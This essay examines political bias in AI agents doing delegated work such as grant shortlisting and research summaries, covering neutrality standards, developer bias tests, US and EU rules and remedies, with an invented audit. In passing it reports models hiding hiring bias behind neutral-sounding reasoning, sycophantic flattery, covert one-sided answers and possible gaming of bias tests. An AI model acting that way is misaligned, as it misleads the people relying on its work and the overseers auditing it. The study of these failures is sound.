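The theory also assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and values, whereas a language model's preferences can change with the task and the person asking. Under the theory, the principal can be uncertain about the agent's values, but she still needs a reasonable estimate of how far they differ from hers. The 3-point example shows that she is unlikely to get one by looking at finished work. Because u includes only what the principal cares about, a delegation that suits the board can be rational and still unfair to applicants.

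### The case that the loss is small

Every alternative to an AI agent has leanings too. A human programme officer has views about need and merit, works more slowly and may resent being checked. In most of the selection studies, models' preferences mattered mainly when candidates were otherwise close, which is when a wrong choice harms the principal least. A principal who saves weeks of work may reasonably accept a 2 per cent loss.

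A system's bias should be compared with that of people doing the same job, and in two hiring studies, relying on a biased system would have made the results less fair. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a database, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and more deliberation by people made the results fairer. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who worked without recommendations chose white and other candidates at similar rates.

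The best argument for AI agents is that a principal can test them repeatedly. A funder can give a model the same application twice, once from a secular charity and once from a church, without the model remembering the first version. A human officer given hundreds of such pairs would notice the repetition. Suppose the model's two decisions agree for 95 per cent of applications, favour the secular version for 4 per cent and favour the church version for 1 per cent. The gap is again 3 points, but detecting it takes only about 430 pairs, compared with 4,350 separate cases in each group.

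Such a test can reveal a small lean before it affects anyone, but only if the funder thinks to test for it. A test that swaps churches for secular charities won't reveal a preference for need over merit. The result also applies only to one model with one set of instructions, so the funder would have to repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model.

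## What counts as neutral, and who requires it?

A funder that tests its agent has to decide beforehand what counts as a fair result. Developers, governments and researchers use at least four standards of neutrality. An agent can treat requests from opposing sides alike, write what both sides accept as fair, follow the evidence even when it favours one side, or serve the stated values of the person or organisation it works for. The same work can meet one standard and fail another.

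### One summary, four sets of instructions

Suppose a state legislator is considering a bill to raise the minimum wage from $12 to $17 an hour, and asks an agent to summarise the research. The agent finds 30 studies (the numbers are invented for this example). Twenty report few or no job losses and ten report substantial ones, but most of the twenty looked at increases of a dollar or two, while most of the ten looked at increases about as large as the bill's. The legislator has said that she cares most about the earnings of the lowest-paid workers and would accept some job losses to raise them.

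| Standard | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Give her the same depth, sources and caveats as it would give an opponent of the bill |
| Equal approval | Write a summary that supporters and opponents both say fairly includes their view |
| Fidelity to evidence | Give the ten studies more weight than their number suggests, and warn that substantial job losses are a real risk |
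| Loyalty to the principal | Lead with the effect on the lowest earnings, and set the job losses against it |

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test because a tester can swap the political side of a request and compare the two responses, without having to settle what a higher minimum wage does. But an agent that left out the ten studies for both the legislator and her opponent would meet this standard while misleading them both. The standard can also reward false balance. If one side of a dispute has 20 good studies and the other has two, equally detailed briefs will make the weaker case look stronger than it is.

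### Approval from both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model's answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each side. People approve an answer if they say it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it or would have written it differently. The idea comes from Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should be able to accept an article's account of their views.

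Stray first rejects two simpler definitions. One is that a neutral model never persuades anybody. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models raised people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away, but the resulting model would resist any change in users' views, even one prompted by good evidence, and might hide facts to prevent it. The shift towards Biden therefore does not by itself prove bias, because it matters whether good arguments or omissions caused it.

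The other rejected definition is objectivity. A summary made only of true statements can still mislead by leaving out key facts, choosing unusual examples or casting doubt on one side's sources. Someone has to decide which facts matter most, and "just present the facts" gives no guidance on that.

Invented survey results for three drafts of the minimum-wage summary show how equal approval would work, and where Stray's wording needs tightening.

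| Draft | Supporters of the bill who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses the 20 studies | 82% | 38% |
| Explains why the two groups of studies differ | 61% | 57% |
| Lists all 30 studies without comment | 48% | 48% |

If approval has to be exactly equal, the bare list wins. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, and by that standard the second draft wins, with 57 per cent. That standard is better, because more people on both sides approve of the second draft than of the list. Stray would presumably keep revising the second draft until the small gap in approval closed.

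The moral case for the standard rests on equal respect for people who hold opposing views, whatever the merits of those views. Stray also expects it to favour accuracy, since people who notice missing evidence will withhold approval. That depends on their being able to notice, and few voters could tell that the 20 studies mostly concern small increases. People who know that their approval shapes the answer could also refuse to approve any draft that mentions an inconvenient finding. Stray accepts that on the most heated subjects the best available answer might get only 20 per cent approval from each side, because partisans tend to see even careful reporting as hostile.

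Someone also has to choose which groups to treat as sides in a dispute. Unions and restaurant owners disagree about the minimum wage, but some economists would rather subsidise low wages through the tax system, and teenagers looking for a first job have their own interests. Stray thinks a practical test could include perhaps three to five groups, and that choosing them is the hardest part of the proposal. Each group counts equally regardless of size, which protects minorities but also gives people a reason to make a fringe position look popular, for instance by planting text in the training data.

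Andrew Hall, one of the researchers who measured perceived slant, made a related case for relying on users' judgements when he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that measuring perceptions gives policymakers a way to start evaluating bias. But his survey question differs from Stray's. Hall's respondents said whether an answer was slanted, and a reader may find an answer slanted and still agree that it describes her side fairly.

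Equal approval from both sides is a better test for a written answer than for a decision. The foundation's shortlist cannot include everyone's perspective, because the night shelter either gets a grant or doesn't. The foundation could instead ask both sides whether its criteria and weights are fair, before the agent applies them.

### Evidence and loyalty

Fidelity to evidence appeals to the legislator, who will vote on a bill with real effects. If the research points one way, a summary that takes a middle position is wrong. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets the goal of political answers that are comprehensive, accurate and balanced, but accuracy and balance may conflict in the minimum-wage case. Judging evidence also takes discretion. An economist who trusts comparisons of neighbouring counties and one who trusts national data could weight the 30 studies differently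 without either making a mistake. The studies also can't determine how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay.

Under a standard of loyalty to the principal, the agent fills that last gap with the legislator's own values. She asked for help with her work, and an agent that applied other priorities would cause agency loss. Anthropic already allows this for customers who build on its models through its API. A footnote to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) exempts them from the company's even-handedness standards and lets them configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Much delegated work is done through the API.

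The danger is that an agent loyal to the legislator will flatter her. It can reasonably put earnings first in the summary to reflect her values, but those values don't change what the ten studies found. An agent that hid the studies would also serve her badly, since an opponent will probably raise them in committee. Her instructions say she would accept "some" job losses but not how many, so the agent still has to choose how alarming to make them sound. The result also affects her constituents, who never instructed the agent.

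In most delegated work, it makes sense for a model to judge what matters by the principal's values and what is true by the evidence. A public body has a further obligation because it acts for people on both sides, so it has more reason than a private foundation to seek criteria that both sides approve of equally.

### Can a model be neutral at all?

Brookings summarises a June 2025 Stanford study's argument against full neutrality, which is that training data contain political biases, users bring their own political signals into a conversation, and a moderate position is itself a political position. The legislator's summary has the same problem on a small scale, because the agent has to put one of the two groups of studies first, and even their order affects what a hurried reader will remember.

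According to the study, developers can still approximate neutrality by having a model decline some political questions, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or label a slanted answer as slanted. Declining is the weakest of these options in practice. In Brookings' political quizzes, most chatbots that first refused picked an answer after one or two reminders, though Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. An agent used to fill 20 places can't decline to choose, but it can disclose that it gave 70 per cent of the weight to need.

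Some drafts are more biased than others, even though there is no perfect midpoint. A draft that left out the ten studies would misrepresent the evidence, fail to win the approval of the bill's opponents, and be disloyal to a legislator who needs to know about the studies. People who disagree about the ideal summary can still agree that restoring the studies improves the draft. Where the standards conflict, as they do over how much prominence to give the job losses, calling one draft "more neutral" hides a choice between standards.

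### Anthropic's paired prompts

Developers have mostly tested what is easiest to automate. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, is a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays and analysis of evidence to funny stories, and the two requests in a pair come from opposing political perspectives. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses on three measures:

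- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models acknowledged the other side much less often. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46 per cent of responses.

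The comparison between companies was not quite like for like, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores.

Anthropic checked the grader by having other models grade some of the responses. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. High agreement between models shows consistency, but models that make the same mistakes will also agree. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.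 This is a serious failure in delegated work because users on one side don't get the work they asked for.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, describes a test built around the different forms that bias can take. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

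- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user had not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests would score some behaviour differently. A model that tells both liberals and conservatives it shares their opinion could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it helps each side as readily as the other. OpenAI's grader should mark it down twice, for voicing opinions and for amplifying the user's stance.

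On OpenAI's scale from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, but were more biased on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions.

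OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations in its consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be about one in 575 political responses, which is a higher rate but still a low one.

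A bad headline score on either company's test is a sign of bias, but it doesn't show which side benefits. A model could also pass both tests while consistently putting one side's considerations first in its balanced answers.

### Newer scores, and the missing test of agents

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives a score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed, down from about 69. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of something. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it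 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found no details of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error, so it ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on Sonnet and Haiku. A grader from outside Anthropic judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. A test this small can't confirm a score of 99 per cent, because a model with a true rate of 92 per cent would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in 20.

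These scores also aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the Claude models in the original comparison had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has since updated the evaluation.

For a principal, the larger gap is that both companies tested conversation rather than work done by agents. Anthropic's test examines single responses to short requests, mostly about US politics. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT's written answers but leaves out web search, because choosing sources involves separate systems. An agent writing the minimum-wage summary would have to search, select studies and decide what to omit before writing. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports tests of agents, but they cover malicious use, covert influence campaigns and resistance to planted instructions. The foundation can therefore learn little from a score of 98.3 per cent about how its agent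 ranks a night shelter against an apprenticeship scheme.

Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque, and says it is unclear whether developers could game them or whether outsiders have audited them. The charge of opacity fits OpenAI better, because it published too little for others to reproduce its test, while Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions. Publishing a test lets outsiders check the result, but also makes it easier for a developer to train a model on the questions.

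### The US procurement rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made neutrality a condition of selling language models to US federal agencies. The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

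That exception adds loyalty to the principal to a rule about neutrality. Suppose an official at the Department of Labor asks an agent for the minimum-wage summary. If she tells it to put low earners first, the order allows the resulting emphasis because she prompted it. If the supplier had built the same emphasis into the model, the supplier would have to disclose that where she could readily find it. The order lets suppliers disclose such judgements through system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and requires the government to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights.

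The exception protects the end user better than anyone else. The official may know about the emphasis, but her superior sees only the finished summary, and an employer affected by the policy may never see even that. The ban on encoding judgements also covers only what a developer does intentionally. If pretraining text sets the direction of most models' lean, as the evidence suggests, much of that lean is unintended. Unintended lean might still breach the broader requirement that models be neutral, but the order sets no standard for how neutral they must be.

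In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, responded with a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It relies on contracts and documents rather than a passing score. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must write the two principles into contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from the supplier, including an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the rules. They can also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Meeting these requirements shows that a supplier has documented its model, but not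 that the model's output is free of political bias.

The order cites, as justification, examples of models that treated groups unequally or distorted facts. One model changed the race of historical figures in images, and another celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to do so for white people. The second example is a failed paired-prompt test, and anyone who accepts equal treatment as a standard should count it as a fault. The government is also a customer, and customers can ordinarily specify what they buy.

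Brookings objects to how the order defines bias. The order's examples of ideology include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all ideas associated with the left, and it lists no equivalent from the right. The wording could also bring the two principles into conflict. If an official asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring, truth-seeking requires an honest account of the research, but a cautious supplier might train its model to avoid the subject. Brookings regards such pressure as an attempt to install conservative values in the name of neutrality.

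The order formally covers only what the government buys, but the companies sell much the same models to everyone. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's November test as a response to an intensifying campaign against "woke AI" and noted that the company was highlighting its neutrality.

### Who tests the government's models?

The people who enforce the neutrality rules also have political interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that federal agencies have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether it favours the president's side. The agencies' evaluations are classified and no independent body audits the models for this sort of bias, so outsiders can't readily judge how the rules work in practice.

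The executive branch has considerable influence over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers, and other departments control export licences and antitrust enforcement. Dillingham and colleagues point out that a company may slant its models without an improper order from officials if it expects the slant to win contracts. They treat this as a danger from either party, and cite as precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

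Dillingham and colleagues also worry about the routine work that staff in Congress and the agencies delegate to commercial models, such as researching policy, drafting memos and summarising bills. A model that lists policy options has to put one first, and its draft can steer the final text even after heavy editing. They want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government offices use, and to publish the results where possible. Until then, they suggest, independent researchers can test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same products as the public. Their argument is about incentives and weak oversight, and they offer no evidence that a US agency has bought a deliberately slanted model.

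### European law

The European Union has no general rule that a model must be politically neutral. Its AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their use. The high-risk category includes recruitment systems, systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Developers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A political lean in a recruitment agent could therefore become a legal problem if it led to unlawful discrimination or threatened fundamental rights.

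Protection against political discrimination is also patchy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but it binds private funders less directly than it binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. The directive on equal treatment in employment covers "religion or belief" but does not name political opinion. Data protection law gives individuals some protection against significant decisions made entirely by machine. It also treats political opinions as especially sensitive data, which makes it harder to collect the information needed to check for political bias.

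The legislator's summary and the foundation's shortlist would probably both fall outside the high-risk category. Neither is meant to sway voters, and a private grant is not a public benefit. Most of the foundation's applicants are organisations, so they could not use the right individuals have to challenge an automated decision.

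## Which remedies have been tested?

The law gives the foundation's applicants little protection from an agent's political lean, so they depend mostly on the people who build and use the agent. Developers can retrain a model, and deployers, who set it up for a particular job, can change its instructions. Users can choose its perspective, and the people it acts for can check its work. Most tests of these remedies examined models' written answers. The main tests on delegated decisions covered race, gender or attitudes to AI rather than party politics.

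### Developers: consistency training

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* targets what it calls covert political bias, in which a model treats matching requests about opposing sides differently without stating an opinion. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations.

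The researchers tested models on 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, asking them to argue that each was good or bad. GPT-5.5 graded the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is how similar the tone and framing are across a pair, judged against a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words and one-sided caveats. Helpfulness consistency is how fully each answer does what the user asked. The researchers wanted high scores on both because a model can do well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness consistency by arguing hard for whatever the prompt suggests.

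They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one covertly left-wing answer and one covertly right-wing answer, then judged where Qwen's answer fell between them. The reward was

reward = balance × substance

An answer's balance score is 4 if it falls at the midpoint, 2 if it has a mild slant and 1 if it has a strong one. Its substance score is 3 if it reaches a real conclusion, 1 if it is noncommittal and 0 if it only lists facts. The two scores are multiplied, so a balanced answer with a conclusion scores 12, while a balanced but noncommittal one scores 4, less than the 6 for a mildly slanted answer with a conclusion.

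The other prompts asked how good or how bad a left- or right-wing position was. The reward was −4 for an incoherent or off-topic answer, −2 for a refusal, and up to +2 for a well-supported answer that addressed strong counterarguments. Gemini graded each of these answers separately, so any consistency between the two sides came from applying the same standard to every answer.

| Measure | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Best other model |
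|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The trained model had the highest average of the two consistency scores under each of four judges, although its sentiment score was only 45.2 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. Training and testing used the same list of techniques, and one of the five test wordings matched the training prompts. But the model also improved on the other four wordings, and Anthropic's test uses quite different requests.

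The model's sentiment score of 61.5 per cent is still some way short of equal treatment, since a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50 per cent. Its own policy preferences moved towards the centre but still leaned left, going from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney +9.5.

The training did not reduce helpfulness on the paper's own measure, and refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 4 per cent to zero. However, the paper's measure counts long caveats and counterarguments as faults, and the paper reports no test of factual accuracy. A principal who needs to hear that an argument is weak may not want a model that argues readily for either side.

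The study's exchange-rate test, which forces a model to trade off lives, came closest to testing a decision. Qwen's valuations of people with different political views typically differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. However, the study did not give the model a job to do, and its main tests covered single answers on mostly American topics.

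### Other changes to the model

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies summarization, which is closer to delegated work. It trains a model on pairs of summaries for the same slanted prompt, making the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. Using a larger model is not enough by itself, because slanted prompts reduced quality by similar amounts in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

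Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) does this using contrasting pairs of Political Compass statements, and aligns the correction across languages. The paper tested the method on answers to the questionnaire, which are weak evidence of how the model would rank applications.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested a similar method on hiring decisions. Models screened résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions against bias worked in simple versions of the task but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to interview only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models justified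 their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading their written reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

To remove the bias, the researchers compared a model's average internal activity on texts about two groups. The difference between the averages gave them a direction along which the model represents race or gender. During screening, they set the activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 2 and the other 4, they would set it to 3 for every candidate. This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by under 0.5 per cent for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for Gemma 3.

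This is the strongest result for any remedy on delegated decisions, but it may not carry over to politics. Race and gender are irrelevant to most jobs, but an agent that could not represent politics might struggle to assess a voter-registration project. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of Claude or GPT do not have.

### Deployers: instructions

Deployers mostly have to rely on prompts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short request for neutrality made answers look less slanted to the Americans they surveyed. But instructions have side effects. When the consistency training researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4. Some of that fall reflects the scoring, because the instructions require the model to end persuasive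 texts with opposing views, which the helpfulness judge can penalise.

An instruction can also overcorrect. In the hiring study by Mao and colleagues, GPT-4o favored applicants who trusted AI over those who used it without comment by 37 points (wins minus losses, as a percentage of comparisons). After an instruction to ignore attitudes to AI, it favored those who used AI without comment by 42 points.

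Changing the scoring procedure worked better, but only partly. The researchers had GPT-4o score skills, impact and professionalism separately, and record the applicant's attitude to AI in a field that did not count towards the score. The model's preference for applicants who trusted AI over those who never mentioned it fell from 81 points to 14, but its preference for those who never mentioned AI over sceptics rose from 13 points to 63. The researchers suggest the sceptics' emphasis on human oversight may be a real job skill that the procedure discounted.

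In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of putting political views in the system prompt and in the user's message. They used 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Some system prompts told the model to answer from the left or the right, and others added positions on nine topics, such as gun control. Another experiment used no political system prompt and put four political questions with their answers in the user's message. The researchers measured the effect as the number of yes answers in the left-wing version minus the number in the right-wing version.

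Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed little in response to either kind of system prompt. The clear exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The examples in the user's message had larger effects, mainly on economic questions, and the effects grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

That success is less convincing because when the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models shifted further than before, but in the wrong political direction. The examples may have changed how likely these models were to answer yes rather than their political leaning. In a final experiment that mixed both wordings across six languages, the GPT-5 models adapted as expected, but most of the others changed little.

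### Why short personas worked elsewhere

These results do not fit well with earlier ones. A sentence or two reversed GPT-4o's ratings of Republican and Democratic statements, and a one-paragraph statement of belief in a system prompt changed the results that Miao and colleagues got from data-analysis agents.

The design of *Political Plasticity* may explain some of the conflict. In the system-prompt experiments, the user's message still contained four non-political questions, such as whether to remove shoes indoors, with random answers. These questions and answers may have weakened the system prompt's effect. The third experiment changed both the position and the form of the political material, so it can't show which change mattered.

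The scoring could also hide changes. Someone on the left might say yes to abortion and no to gun ownership, and someone on the right the reverse. Each gives one yes answer for personal freedom, so the difference in score is zero even though both answers changed. This probably explains only part of the result, because Bianchi and colleagues also describe the proportion of changed answers as low. Model size does not explain the result, since a model with 2 billion parameters moved more than GPT-4.1.

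The task may matter most, because a long data analysis gives a belief many chances to affect the result, rather than the single chance it has in a yes-or-no question. A system prompt that has little effect on a questionnaire may still have a large effect on a long task, so deployers need to test it on the task itself.

### Users: an explicit choice of perspective

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall proposes that people openly choose a political perspective. A chatbot can infer a user's politics from earlier conversations and adjust its answer without saying so. Hall argues that such guesses tend to become flattery, and cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after users found it too agreeable.

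In his prototype, the user first reads an answer meant to be neutral and can then select a perspective from a menu. He sketches three ways to build this into a chatbot:

- **An invitation after the answer.** This causes the least friction, but few people may accept it.
- **Answers side by side.** Users see more than one view, but have more to read, and someone has to choose which views to show.
- **A choice made in advance.** This is the most explicit option. It is also a nuisance for people who rarely discuss politics, and they may forget what they chose.

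Someone also has to write the perspectives without caricaturing them. Hall suggests companies could work with political groups, let outsiders offer their own versions, or draw on the published texts of known politicians. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that offering models with different politics would make people feel less coerced, though it would add to worries about echo chambers.

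Hall built the prototype to illustrate the idea, and he lists experiments that companies still need to run, such as testing whether people learn more from explicit choices than from silent personalisation. A political label is also too vague for delegated work. An agent told to be "conservative" would still have to decide whether to rank apprenticeships above parenting classes, and the label may affect how it reads evidence as well as how it weighs need. The foundation would do better to decide directly how much weight each criterion gets, though its applicants would have no say in either case.

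### Principals: auditing the shortlist

A principal can audit an agent without retraining it. All the numbers in the foundation's audit below are invented.

The board writes down its criteria before the agent reads any applications. Merit carries 70 per cent of the weight and need 30 per cent, and the board states what counts as evidence for each. The agent scores merit and need separately, and a simple program applies the weights.

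There is some evidence that written specifications narrow the range of results. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the method that one human team had documented in the study of football referees. The AI analysts were free to depart from it, but their estimates still clustered around that team's result. Since the data and published findings are well known, some of the agreement may have come from the models' training.

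Next, the board tests for a lean with matched cases. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) provide a useful design in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models each estimated salaries in two recruiter roles. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by about 1 to 2.8 per cent.

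The researchers also repeated some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers varied anyway. They tested names, honorifics and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. An audit that describes one party's supporters more warmly could therefore mistake a reaction to the wording for a political lean.

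The foundation avoids this by changing one word. It adds a sentence to each of last year's 200 applications saying that the director once volunteered for a Democratic campaign, then makes a second copy with "Republican" in place of "Democratic". Two models score each copy in a fresh session.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Average difference in merit score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, same copy scored twice | 0.01 | 0.06 |
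| Model A, Democratic minus Republican | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Model B, Democratic minus Republican | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Model A's difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 80. Scores can reveal a small lean with fewer cases than accept-or-reject decisions, which required about 430 pairs to detect a 3-point gap.

The board then works out whether the lean could change a grant. Merit counts for 70 per cent of the total score, so a difference of 0.15 in merit adds about 0.1 to an applicant's total. Of the four projects competing for the last two places, the apprenticeships and parenting classes score 7.8 and 7.5, and the night shelter is next at 6.6, so a lean of 0.1 can't change the result. With equal weights, three projects would tie at 7, and even a lean of 0.075 could decide who got the money.

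Both models now score this year's applications and log their narrow rejections with reasons. Model B gives the parenting classes 7 for merit instead of 9 because it gives less weight to parents' testimony. This lowers their total to 6.1, so the shelter takes the last available place. The board reads both applications and chooses between them without first seeing which one each model scored higher, because people tend to follow an AI system's recommendation.

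| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Write criteria and score them separately | Partial. Mao and colleagues reduced some biases this way but made another worse. |
| Run matched cases and repeat prompts | Good for detecting race and gender bias in hiring. Using the method for political cues in grant applications is a reasonable inference. |
| Compare a second model | Partial. Bertran and colleagues found that models reach different conclusions, but did not test the comparison as a remedy. |
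| Log rejected options | Partial. An auditor with full transcripts removed many result-seeking analyses but not the whole gap. |
| Have people decide the differing cases | Reasonable inference only. |

In data analysis, a log of rejected specifications can also be used to calculate an m-value. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a result is unbiased, because both models may lean the same way. Changing the model also does not cancel the effect of a slanted instruction, as Miao and colleagues found with Codex.

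### How much discretion to remove

Each detail the board specifies leaves less room for a political lean, but also takes time and limits the agent's use of its own judgement. Suppose delegation saves the board 60 hours. Agreeing on the weights takes two hours and prevents the 2.5-point loss on the shortlist. Writing a manual on how to score every kind of evidence takes another 40 hours and prevents a further half-point loss. The weights are clearly worth specifying, but the manual would use up most of the time that delegation saves.

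Strict rules can also produce worse decisions. If a flood hits the city after the board has fixed its criteria, an agent that follows them exactly may reject the best emergency project. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall describes a similar problem in political advice, where models designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them. A grant agent that did the same might accept all applicants' accounts of their own success, which would favour those who made the boldest claims.

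The foundation should therefore make the choices that depend on its values itself, such as setting the weights and deciding who counts as a beneficiary. It can let the agent assess more of the evidence, since that is most of the work the foundation wants done, and use matched cases to check the agent's judgements.
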